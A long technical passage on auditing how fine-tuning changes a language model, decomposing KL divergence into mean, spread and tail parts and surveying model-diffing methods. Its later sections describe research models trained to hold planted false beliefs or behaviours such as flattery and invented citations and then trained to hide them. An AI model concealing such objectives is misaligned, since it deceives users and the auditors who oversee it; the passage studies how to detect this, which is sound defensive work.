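An auditor who has only text can estimate a lower bound on the KL from the observed rates, subject to sampling error, but the true value could be far larger. If the base model's weights are public, the auditor can compute its log-probabilities independently and needs only the tuned model's log-probabilities from the developer.

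The auditor must use log-probabilities computed before any temperature or truncation is applied. Some services return them only for the twenty or so most likely tokens at each position. If the tuned model's token isn't on the base model's list, its base probability is at most the lowest one listed, so the auditor can calculate only a lower bound on the log-ratio.

Hidden reasoning is a harder obstacle. Many models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and a developer may show only the answer. The probability of that answer is a sum over every passage of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can calculate. The auditor therefore needs either to see the reasoning or to have the developer score the full text and disclose the two totals for each response. If the developer does the scoring, the auditor also needs a way to check the scores, such as rerunning a random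 selection under supervision.

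## Splitting the change into mean, spread and tail components

To see how much of KL(tuned‖base) comes from a change in one statistic T, such as a reward score or response length, we can divide it exactly into four parts: changes in T's mean, in its spread and in its extreme values, and changes in the responses that don't affect T. The size of each part depends on the order in which we separate them.

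### Changes in T and changes among responses with the same T

For a single prompt, let $P$ be the tuned model's distribution over responses, $Q$ the base model's, and $P_T$ and $Q_T$ the distributions of T under each. The probability of a response $y$ with $T(y)=t$ is the probability of $t$ times the probability of $y$ given $t$. The log-ratio of $y$ is therefore a sum of two log-ratios, and averaging over the tuned model's responses gives the chain rule:

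$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P_T\|Q_T) + \mathbb{E}_{t\sim P_T}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|t)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|t)\big)\big].$$

The earlier three-response prompt has base probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and measured tuned probabilities of 0.336, 0.264 and 0.400. Let T be 1 if the response begins with "Yes", as B and C do, and 0 otherwise. The share of "Yes" responses rises from 40% to 66.4%, which accounts for 0.142 nats. Among the "Yes" responses, C's share rises from 25% to 60%. This shift has a KL divergence of 0.277 nats, which contributes 0.184 nats when weighted by the 66.4% of tuned responses that begin with "Yes". The two contributions add up to the total change of 0.326 nats.

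A tilt in T alone multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same T by the same factor, so it makes the second term zero. Here that term is more than half the total, so a tilt by "Yes" can't fully explain the change. A second term of zero would not prove that the change is an exponential tilt, because best-of-N sampling also treats responses with equal rewards alike but reweights them by rank.

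With log-probabilities from both models, an auditor can run this test directly by drawing many responses to one prompt and checking whether those with the same T have the same log-ratio. To put a number on the second term, the auditor can estimate KL(P_T‖Q_T) and subtract it from the total. Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, describe a method that needs no bins. For $n$ tuned values and $m$ base values of T, it is approximately

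$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i} + \log\frac{m}{n-1},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from the $i$-th tuned value to its $k$-th nearest tuned neighbour, and $\nu_i$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest base value. If base values are scarce where tuned values are common, $\nu_i$ is large and so is the estimate. The method suits continuous scores. Word counts produce ties and distances of zero, so for those it is better to compare the observed shares.

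The comparison has to be made separately for each prompt, because pooling the values of T from all prompts can only lower the first term, which makes the second look too large.

A tuned model can also be a good tilt but weaker than its developers intended. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) compares a model that generates molecules with the exact tilt it should follow. At moderate strengths, the predicted property changed by only 50–54% as much as it would have under the exact tilt, and the model's KL from that tilt was 51–56% of the untilted model's KL from it. To identify the kind of change, an auditor should therefore fit the tilt to the tuned model's own average of T and report the shortfall from the intended strength separately.

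### Nested projections

To divide the change in T further, start from the base model $P_0$ and add requirements one at a time. Let $P_1$ be the closest distribution to $P_0$ that has the tuned model's average of T. Let $P_2$ be the closest that also has its average of T², and $P_3$ the closest that also has its share of responses with T above some threshold $c$. All three are tilts of the base model, and the last has the form

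$$P_3(y) \propto P_0(y)\,\exp\big(\lambda_1 T + \lambda_2 T^2 + \lambda_3\,\mathbb{1}[T>c]\big).$$

The tuned model $P$ has the right average of T, so by the Pythagorean identity KL(P‖P₀) = KL(P‖P₁) + KL(P₁‖P₀). Now $P_2$ is a tilt of $P_1$ as well as of $P_0$, because dividing one exponential factor by another leaves an exponential factor in the same statistics. It is therefore also the closest distribution to $P_1$ that meets both requirements, and the identity applies again to KL(P‖P₁). A third use, for $P_3$, gives

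$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_0)}_{\text{mean}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|P_1)}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_3\|P_2)}_{\text{tail}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_3)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

No term can be negative. The three tilts depend only on T, so the remainder contains all of the second term of the chain rule, plus any changes in T that the three requirements do not capture. The sum is also exact over many prompts if the requirements concern averages over the whole set, the multipliers are the same for every prompt, and each KL is an average over prompts.

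This construction comes from information geometry, which treats families of probability distributions as curved spaces. Shun-ichi Amari published it in a 2001 paper on hierarchies of probability distributions. Nakahara and Amari (2002), in *Information-Geometric Measure for Neural Spikes*, applied it to groups of neurons that either fire or stay silent in a short interval. They divided the KL between two firing patterns into parts from the neurons' average firing rates, from pairs that fire together, and from triples. The average rates correspond to T's mean here, and the interactions correspond to its spread and tail. *A Complete Decomposition of KL Error using Refined Information* (2024) extends the approach to any chosen collection of interactions between discrete variables.

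Economic forecasters use the same projections under the name entropic tilting. According to *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), Robertson and colleagues introduced the method in 2005, and forecasters typically start from a baseline forecast and find the closest one that agrees with partial information, such as a mean and a few percentiles. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) sets the mean of a total $Y$ to $F$ and its variance to $V$ by requiring $Y-F$ and $Y^2-F^2-V$ to average zero. These two conditions also define $P_2$. Forecasters use the projections to build a new distribution, while an auditor wants to account for an existing one.

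### A worked example

Suppose the base model's scores on some prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After tuning, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and 2% of the scores are above 3.

Tilting a standard normal distribution by $e^{\lambda T}$ moves its mean to λ and leaves its standard deviation at 1. $P_1$ is therefore normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the mean component is 1²/2 = 0.500 nats.

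The tuned average of T² is the squared mean plus the variance, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Matching it makes $P_2$ normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Its KL from the base model is

$$\tfrac12\big(0.25 + 1 - 1 - \ln 0.25\big) = 0.818 \text{ nats},$$

so the spread component is 0.818 − 0.500 = 0.318.

For $P_2$, a score of 3 is four standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.003% of scores are higher. By the binary relative entropy formula, raising that share to 2% takes at least 0.109 nats. The true tail component is larger because the mean and standard deviation must stay fixed. Moving 2% of scores to above 3 raises both, so the other 98% must shift down and bunch together. Solving for all three multipliers gives this 98% a mean of about 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.41, and gives a tail component of 0.151 nats.

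The three components add up to 0.969 nats. Any tuned model that fits the description differs from the base model by at least this much, and any excess is the remainder.

When the base scores are normal, $P_2$ gives T the normal distribution with the tuned mean and variance. Çadırcı and Singull show that the KL from any distribution to the normal with the same mean and variance is the normal's entropy minus the distribution's own. For a tuned standard deviation $s$, the change in T that the mean and spread don't account for is therefore $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e s^2)$ minus the entropy of the tuned scores. To test whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, they simulate many samples from the matching normal and repeat the calculation on each.

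### The order of matching

The total relative entropy doesn't depend on the order in which we impose the requirements, but the components do. Suppose we match the average of T² first. The target of 1.25 is only slightly above the base value of 1, so the closest distribution is a slightly wider normal, still centred on 0, with a relative entropy of 0.013 nats. Matching the mean then adds 0.805 nats. The multiplier on T² changes sign, from +0.1 when T² is the only requirement to −1.5 when the mean is matched too.

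This is because T² measures spread only around zero. An auditor could instead begin with the average of (T − 1)², which measures spread around the tuned mean, and would get 0.705 nats for the spread and 0.113 nats for the mean. A good reason to start with the mean is that both versions then lead to the same $P_2$.

The tail component is even more sensitive:

| Order | Mean | Second moment | Tail | Sum |
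|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, second moment, tail | 0.500 | 0.318 | 0.151 | 0.969 |
| Second moment, mean, tail | 0.805 | 0.013 | 0.151 | 0.969 |
| Mean, tail, second moment | 0.500 | 0.0002 | 0.469 | 0.969 |
| Tail, mean, second moment | 0.465 | 0.469 | 0.035 | 0.969 |

Shifting the mean to 1 while keeping the original spread would put 2.3% of scores above 3, so a tail of 2% is surprising only because the rest of the scores are less spread out. The tail component of 0.151 nats therefore doesn't mean that tuning made high scores much more common than a plain tilt would have.

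Choosing better statistics doesn't generally solve this problem. Nakahara and Amari explain that, for three neurons, the curvature of the space of distributions rules out coordinates in which average rates, pairs and triples are all independent of one another. They also warn that the terms measure pure interactions when the starting distribution is uniform, but may not when it isn't, even though they still add up. For an auditor, then, the spread component is only the extra change needed to match the spread after matching the mean. Neurons at least have a natural order, from single cells to pairs to triples. *Information Decomposition on Structured Space* (2016) generalises Amari's hierarchy to variables with only a partial order, but an auditor still has to decide where the tail belongs in the order.

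### Plotting the log density ratio

A plot shows the shape of the change without any choice of order. For one prompt, divide the range of T into bins and plot the log of the tuned share over the base share in each bin. A tilt in T gives a straight line whose slope is the multiplier. A change of spread beyond what the tilt produces bends the line, downward at both ends if the scores have bunched together and upward if they have spread out. A tail requirement adds a jump at the threshold. In the worked example the heights are:

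| T | Mean only | Mean and spread | Mean, spread and tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | −6.8 | −10.2 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| just below 3 | 2.5 | −2.8 | −7.2 |
| just above 3 | 2.5 | −2.8 | 4.1 |

The distribution of real data will rarely jump exactly at the auditor's threshold. A new cluster of extreme responses is more likely to appear as a second hump, which a single threshold can only approximate as a jump.

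The plot also gives a bound on how much of the change in T the three statistics miss. The projection is the closest tilt by these statistics to the tuned distribution, so Bec and colleagues bound its error by the error of any other such tilt. If an auditor finds a tilt whose log density is within 0.05 of the tuned distribution's everywhere, the leftover change in T is at most 0.05 nats.

Sociologists have drawn similar plots for decades. Handcock and Janssen (2002), in *Statistical Inference for the Relative Density*, compared the earnings of white women and white men in the 1990 US census by plotting the ratio of the two densities against the men's percentiles. Women were 2.2 times as frequent as men at earnings of around $7,500. They then rescaled the men's earnings to match the women's median, which split the ratio into a location factor and a shape factor. Location explained most of the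 gap, while shape reduced the share of women at both extremes by 20 to 40%. In a separate comparison of women's earnings over time, relative to each year's average, the ratio became U-shaped from the early 1980s because both very low and very high earnings had become more common. An increase in spread would produce the same U shape in an audit.

Rescaling, however, differs from tilting because it moves the whole distribution, possibly to values that the base model never produced. Handcock and Janssen also warn that the usual smoothed estimates of the ratio are too low near the ends of the range. An auditor would look for a tail change there, so raw counts are safer.

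#### An unchanged spread

Tilting moves the mean and leaves the standard deviation the same at every multiplier only when the base distribution is normal, as in the worked example. The derivative of the mean with respect to the multiplier is the variance. If the variance is constant, log Z must therefore be a quadratic function of the multiplier, and only a normal base distribution has a quadratic log Z.

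Suppose response lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 words, so the standard deviation is also 200. A tilt that shortens the mean to 100 also halves the standard deviation, but the spread component is still zero. A standard deviation that stayed at 200 would indicate a change beyond the tilt. For other base distributions, a tilt of one particular strength can return the standard deviation to its original value, as when a refusal rate goes from 30% to 70%.

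#### Plots that pool prompts

Pooling prompts can also make a perfect tilt look like something else. Suppose the base scores have mean 0 on one prompt and mean 4 on another, both with standard deviation 1, and tuning raises both means by 1. On each prompt, the plot is a straight line with slope 1. When the prompts are pooled, the plot rises from −0.5 at T = 0 to 0.5 at T = 1, falls to −0.8 at T = 3, and rises back to 0.5 at T = 5. Plotting a few prompts separately avoids this. For the numerical split, the auditor can subtract the base model's average for each prompt from T before squaring, so that differences between prompts don't count as spread.

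### A published comparison of response lengths

No published audit of a language model appears to have used the full split into mean, spread, tail and remainder. The nearest work divides the change in other ways. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures the KL between a base model and its reinforcement-trained version at each token. It also considers text generated by one of these models, except that the second model chooses the token wherever their next-token KL exceeds some ε. The KL of this mixed text from the second model's text is at most ε times the expected number of tokens chosen by the first model. This shows where in a response the change occurs, but doesn't relate the change to a statistic of the whole response.

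Published averages do allow a rough version of the mean and spread components. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, tried to make models answer mathematics problems in fewer tokens. One method adds a fixed number to each token's score at every step, and the other trains a small set of extra weights with GRPO. They report average lengths on 5,000 problems with 95% intervals. Multiplying the half-width of an interval by √5000/1.96, about 36, recovers the standard deviation. The components below treat the lengths as normal:

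| Model | Mean length | Standard deviation | Mean component | Spread component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 941 | 252 | | |
| Llama-8B, fixed bias | 864 | 325 | 0.046 | 0.079 |
| Llama-8B, GRPO | 466 | 239 | 1.78 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-9B, base | 316 | 170 | | |
| Gemma-9B, fixed bias | 299 | 220 | 0.005 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-9B, GRPO | 5.5 | 5.4 | 1.66 | 2.95 |

The fixed bias shortened Gemma's responses by only 5% on average but raised their standard deviation by 29%, so most of the measured change is in the spread, and an auditor who looked only at average length would have missed it. By contrast, GRPO seems to have halved the average length of Llama's responses with almost no change in spread, as a tilt by length would if the base lengths were normally distributed.

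The base lengths probably weren't normally distributed. The third base model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 1,018 tokens with a standard deviation of only 57, which suggests that most of its responses ran into a limit of about 1,024. If the same limit applied to Llama, its base lengths must have been very uneven too. A model that writes 1,024 tokens 90% of the time and 177 tokens the other 10%, for example, has about the same mean and standard deviation as the Llama base. Tilting that model to a mean of 466 would raise its standard deviation to about 400, so a measured value of 239 would be a large change in spread. For Qwen, treating lengths as normal gives a mean component of 86 nats after GRPO, but this figure depends too much on the normal curve's far tail to be meaningful. An auditor needs the base lengths themselves, not just their mean and standard deviation.

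Cohen and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so each model gave one answer per problem. The spread in the table is therefore variation between problems, not between possible answers to the same problem. The components describe the pooled lengths and give little information about KL(tuned‖base) at temperature 1.

The scale of T also matters. In the fixed-bias method, the reward for a response was the log of the ratio of the length limit to the response's length. With β = 1, the exact optimum multiplies each response's base probability by a constant divided by its length, so a response half as long gets twice the weight. The log of this multiplier is a straight line when plotted against log length, but a curve when plotted against length. Where the reward is known, an auditor should choose the scale on which it is linear. Otherwise, the plot will show a change of spread that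 comes only from the choice of scale.

### Several correlated statistics

Auditors will usually want to track more than one statistic. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that, with several statistics, the covariance rule for a tilt by one statistic holds for each multiplier separately.

Suppose reward and length are jointly normal under the base model, each with standard deviation 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. Tuning raises the average reward by 1 and the average length by 0.5. Matching the average reward requires 0.500 nats of relative entropy and also raises the average length by 0.5, so matching the length adds nothing. If length is matched first, it requires 0.125 nats, and matching the reward adds another 0.375. In the joint fit the multiplier on length is zero, so a tilt by reward alone accounts for the changes in both averages. An auditor who tested only length would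 have found a real change but could easily have attributed it to the wrong cause.

Five statistics can be matched in 120 different orders. Testing each statistic first and last takes little compute, but other orders can give values outside the range of those two results. In the worked example, the tail component is 0.035 when the tail comes first, 0.151 when it comes last, and 0.0002 when it comes directly after the mean. The auditor should choose the main order before seeing the tuned model's results, put the statistics that the developers are known to have rewarded first, and publish the results for at least one other order. Khalifa and colleagues confirm that constraints can be added incrementally, so the auditor can add a statistic suggested later to the end without changing the earlier components.

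### Thresholds and rare events

The auditor should also fix the threshold in advance. It could be a level with a practical meaning, such as a harm score at which the developer would withdraw the model, or a high percentile of the base scores. The choice can determine whether a tail change appears at all. In the worked example's fitted distribution, the 2% of extreme scores lie just above 3. The binary formula gives a minimum tail component of 0.109 nats for a threshold of 3, but 0.036 for 2.5 and 0.0001 for 2, where the matched normal has a similar share of scores above the threshold. At 3.5 the component is almost zero again, because few of the extreme scores are that high. An auditor who tries many thresholds and reports only the largest component will exaggerate the change, so it is better to choose two or three and report the results for all of them.

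Scores above 3 are rare, so estimates of their frequency are noisy for both the base and tuned models. If 100 of 5,000 independent tuned responses score above 3, the estimated rate of 2% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and the estimate of 0.109 nats has a standard error of 0.013. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that a sample of only 100 tuned responses contains no score above 3.

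The tail is harder to estimate for the base model. Only about seven of 5,000 base responses will score above 3, and the estimated tail of $P_2$ depends on the weights of those seven. However, an error of a factor of two in that estimate changes the tail component by only 0.014 nats. If no base response is above the threshold, the fit has no solution, but the auditor can still calculate a lower bound. Finding none in 5,000 is consistent with a base rate of up to 0.06%, and raising that to 2% takes at least 0.051 nats. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, extend entropic tilting to cases like this, in which the auditor knows only a bound on an average.

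Small components need a check against chance, because sampling noise makes every estimate positive. Nakahara and Amari give a simple test based on the fact that, if a requirement adds nothing, 2N times its estimated component approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, where N is the number of independent observations. With 5,000 responses, noise alone produces an estimate above 0.0004 nats about 5% of the time. This cutoff treats the base averages as exact. It roughly doubles if they come from a sample of the same size, and rises further if many responses share a prompt.

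Errors in the measured averages also move the projection. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) works this out for language models that simulate survey respondents, whose answers it tilts to match known totals. If $Q_t$ is the projection with the true averages and $Q_a$ the projection with the estimated ones, tilting to the estimates brings the model closer to the truth only if KL(Q_t‖Q_a) is smaller than KL(Q_t‖base). When the change and the sample are both small, an auditor's estimates can easily fail that condition. Shalizi, reviewing a book on the sociologists' method, similarly allows that an old-fashioned comparison of means and variances may be better when data are very limited or very bad.

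### The audit report

The report should let a reader repeat the calculation and see how much depends on the auditor's choices. Here is a made-up report for a model that matches the worked example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Models, prompts and sampling | Named checkpoints, one set of 2,000 user prompts, temperature 1 |
| Statistic and scale | Reward score, in base standard deviations |
| Order and threshold, fixed in advance | Mean, second moment, share above 3 |
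| Measured values, base to tuned | Mean 0 to 1, standard deviation 1 to 0.5, share above 3 from 0.13% to 2% |
| Total KL(tuned‖base) | 1.600 nats per response |
| Mean component | 0.500 |
| Spread component | 0.318 |
| Tail component | 0.151 |
| Remainder: other changes in T | 0.051 |
| Remainder: changes among responses with the same T | 0.580 |
| Alternative order | With the tail before the second moment: tail 0.0002, spread 0.469 |

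Each number in the table should have a confidence interval, which the auditor can get by resampling whole prompts and repeating the fit. Density plots for a few prompts should appear next to the table, because they would show any second peak, which a single threshold describes badly.

The measured values should come before the components because nats don't measure importance. If scores above 3 mean the model has given dangerous instructions, a rise from 0.13% to 2% matters more than anything else in the table, even though its component is the smallest of the three. The largest item in this example is the 0.580 nats among responses with the same reward score, which no tilt by that score could have produced.

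## Finding changes that the chosen statistics miss

The made-up audit left 0.631 of its 1.600 nats in the remainder, most of it among responses with the same reward score. The remainder could be harmless rewording or a habit that nobody thought to count, and its size doesn't show which. The log-ratios contain the whole change in the model's responses to the sampled prompts, so the auditor has to find readable statistics that summarise them.

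### The search loop

After fitting a tilt by the statistics $\phi_i$, the auditor can compute the part of each response's log-ratio that the tilt doesn't explain:

$$u(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} - \Big[\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x,y) - \log Z(x)\Big].$$

The average of $u$ over the tuned model's responses is the remainder. A response with a high $u$ is more common than the fitted tilt predicts, and one with a very negative $u$ is rarer. The search then goes round a loop:

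1. Rank a batch of tuned responses from the highest $u$ down, and a batch of base responses from the lowest $u$ up. The base responses reveal habits that the tuned model has dropped.
2. Compare the top of each list with ordinary responses to similar prompts, and describe a property that sets them apart, such as ending with an offer of further help.
3. Turn the property into a statistic and measure its average in the tuned responses and under the fitted tilt.
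4. Add the statistic and refit all the multipliers.
5. Recompute the average of $u$ on fresh prompts and responses, and keep the statistic if the average has clearly fallen.

Because $u$ adds up over tokens, long responses tend to crowd both ends of the ranking. Ranking within groups of similar length avoids this.

For a yes-or-no property, the binary formula gives the minimum amount by which step 4 reduces the remainder. Suppose 60% of tuned responses end with an offer of help, but the fitted tilt predicts 20%. Adding this statistic accounts for at least 0.382 nats, so the remainder falls from 0.631 to at most 0.249. A phrase that appears in 2% of tuned responses instead of the predicted 1% accounts for only 0.004 nats on its own, though it may look just as striking in a list of examples.

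Step 5 uses fresh responses because a useless statistic can seem to help by chance. In a 5% significance test, about ten of every 200 useless statistics would do so. On fresh responses, with the multipliers held fixed, a useless statistic tends to raise the average of $u$.

A language model can do the reading in step 2. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of listing the differences between models. In one, a language model described the differences. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The two methods performed about equally well, and the language model usually described the differences more abstractly.

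### Explaining rewards and preference data

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) applies a similar loop to a reward instead of a log-ratio. Its program, Obj-Disco, approximates the reward by combining scores for readable objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity". In each round, the program selects the prompts where the approximation is worst and shows a language model how the responses to them changed during training. The model suggests new objectives, and the program picks the one that reduces the error most. Before the program accepts that objective, other language models score responses using only its description, to check that the description matches what the score measures.

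One test of Obj-Disco used GRPO to train a model on an open-source reward for helpfulness. Obj-Disco found a harmful objective, such as greater permissiveness about illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials. A language model that saw one random sample and immediately listed objectives never found one. A fixed list of 15 hand-written objectives found one in 44.1% of trials, so a good checklist is a strong baseline. Intermediate checkpoints seemed to help in a very small comparison, where Obj-Disco found harmful behaviour in three of four trials with them and one of four without.

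Chen and colleagues also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. These models earned over 90% of the true reward that the originals earned. That percentage is hard to interpret because a reward has no natural zero. In the three-response example, adding 10 to every reward would give the untrained base model a score of 10.5/11.064, or 95%. The gain over the base model would be a better measure. If training stopped well short of the tilt, explaining the reward would not fully explain how the model changed.

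Preference data can suggest which statistics to check before anyone samples the tuned model. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets in which people had chosen between two responses. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model named the features from examples, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the choice, holding response length constant.

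The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. In data from LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points. An auditor of a model trained on these votes should include refusals and formatting in the initial list of statistics.

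Movva and colleagues checked the features against explanations that some annotators had written. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features are only correlated with people's choices, and the analysis left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

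Readable features may explain people's preferences much better than they explain the differences between responses. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked a language model for reasons to choose one option over another, and condensed the reasons into named dimensions. Fifteen dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between embeddings of language model responses, compared with 14–17% for wines, films and moral dilemmas. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone, but tuning can still change it, and every such change adds to the relative entropy. An auditor should therefore expect readable features to leave some of the relative entropy unexplained, even after a good search.

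A search that finds nothing is also ambiguous. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. In one of six preference datasets, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. As the paper points out, that dataset may have had no surface pattern, or it may have had one that the features couldn't express.

### Diff Mining

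Ranking responses can't reveal a change on a topic that the prompts never raise. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for traces of such changes in ordinary web text. Their method uses logits, the scores that a model gives every token before converting them to probabilities. With the recommended settings, it works as follows:

1. Run both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
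2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit from the tuned model's for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Mark the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
4. Count each token's marks across all positions, and list the 100 tokens with the most.

One test model had learned false facts about baking, such as that cakes need frozen butter and a 450°F oven. The logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. The logit for "Applied", which has little to do with baking, rose at 20,179 positions, by an average of 0.67. Averaging the increases for each token often gave noisy results or none, so the method counts marks instead.

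A single list mixes everything training changed. To separate topics, Kocher and colleagues put the marked increases into a table with a row for each position and a column for each token, with zeros everywhere else. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table as the product of two much smaller tables. One gives the weight of each topic at each position, and the other the weight of each token in each topic. No weight can be negative, so topics can only add to one another. Tokens that rise at the same positions tend to end up in the same topic.

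They tried this on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, and asked for five topics. One consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about programming. The other three reflected the form of the text. One of these contained fragments of words in capitals, which matched the headings in the training documents. Another contained lower-case word endings, and the last contained assorted words with the same spacing and capitalisation.

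#### Planted beliefs

A harder test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The tokens listed from web text related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, they included "chocolate", and one belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The list depended on the choice of text. A multilingual collection produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

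Kocher and colleagues could see the list of beliefs when they made these matches, and some of the matches are loose. For example, they matched "math" to a belief that reward models give higher scores to responses that reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor who saw only the word "Kotlin" would know to ask about that programming language, but would not know that the belief was about nullable types.

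#### Token scores and log-ratios

These counts don't break down KL(tuned‖base), because the text comes from the web instead of the tuned model and the counts ignore how probable each token is. Suppose tuning raises one token's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million, and another's from 40% to 60%. If the other logits stay the same, the rare token's logit rises by 4.6 and the common token's by 0.8, so the rare token ranks higher. But the rare token's change adds less than a millionth of a nat to the relative entropy, while the common token's adds 0.08. The method can detect very faint traces, but a high count doesn't show that the model's behaviour has changed much.

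The method also counts only increases, so it can't directly show what the model has stopped saying. When Kocher and colleagues tested a model trained never to say "smile", the list instead contained related words such as "photos" and "selfies".

Common words and formatting can dominate the list because they appear almost anywhere, while a change tied to one topic may affect few positions. Of the 52 most-marked tokens for the model with planted beliefs, six are digits and ten are words such as "for", "and" and "I". Kocher and colleagues remove common words before grading a list. An auditor should also look at the full list, because those words may reflect a real change in style. For example, the top tokens for a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Alright".

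An auditor can use a token list by writing prompts about its topics, sampling responses from both models, and turning any difference into a statistic of whole responses. The auditor can then add that statistic to the search loop.

### Reading changes from internal activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) of base and tuned models on 10,000 random web texts. They took the difference between the models' middle-layer activations and averaged it across the texts at each of the first five token positions.

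They interpreted the average difference in two main ways. They inserted it into an unrelated prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. They also added it to the tuned model's activations as the model wrote, which pushed its answers towards the training data. For example, when they asked a model with the false baking facts for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a text about a "Cake Baking Method". They call this combination the Activation Difference Lens.

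They tested it on 33 narrowly trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or harmful advice, some had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned to love cats. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and another language model graded its answer from 1 (nothing correct) to 5. For most of the models, an answer only had to identify the broad topic to get a 2.

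| Information available to the agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses and 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues warn that these models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. Their training texts all shared a theme, so training apparently made that theme more likely in every context. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad training that turned a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Preference fine-tuning usually covers many topics, so its traces will probably be less clear than those in the table.

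Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with this method on versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned the false baking facts. The training mixtures ranged from no web text to twice as much web text as baking documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining listed a larger share of relevant tokens and helped the GPT-5 agent earn better grades. A grade of 3 required identifying the exact topic and at least one fact in general terms, while a 5 required more than three quarters of the facts in general terms and at least a quarter exactly. The result is encouraging for audits of more varied training, but it comes from one small model and one set of facts.

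Explanations based on internal features also depend on the auditor's choices. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied models fine-tuned on simulated workplace logs to detect misconduct. He looked for features of the difference between tuned and base activations that were more active on days with misconduct. In one dataset, many of the selected features changed when those days were compared with a different group of workers. In another, removing the selected features made the model's predictions worse, but no more so on days with misconduct than on matched normal days. It is therefore safer to use an internal feature to suggest a statistic, and then measure that statistic in the model's responses.

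### Testing an audit on planted changes

To learn how much an audit misses, the auditor needs models whose changes someone else knows. The easiest test requires no training. A colleague secretly chooses a statistic and a multiplier, which define a tilted version of the base model. The colleague then draws an exact sample from it by accepting or rejecting base responses, and calculates the log-ratios from the weights. The auditor should recover the statistic and find a remainder close to zero. This tests the calculations and the search, but not whether the audit works on the messier changes that real training makes.

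*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test. It uses 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Each copy learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it, and was then trained, by one of two methods, not to confess. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the behaviour per run.

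| Tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, with activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, with summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, with a second model writing varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, with a second model writing varied raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

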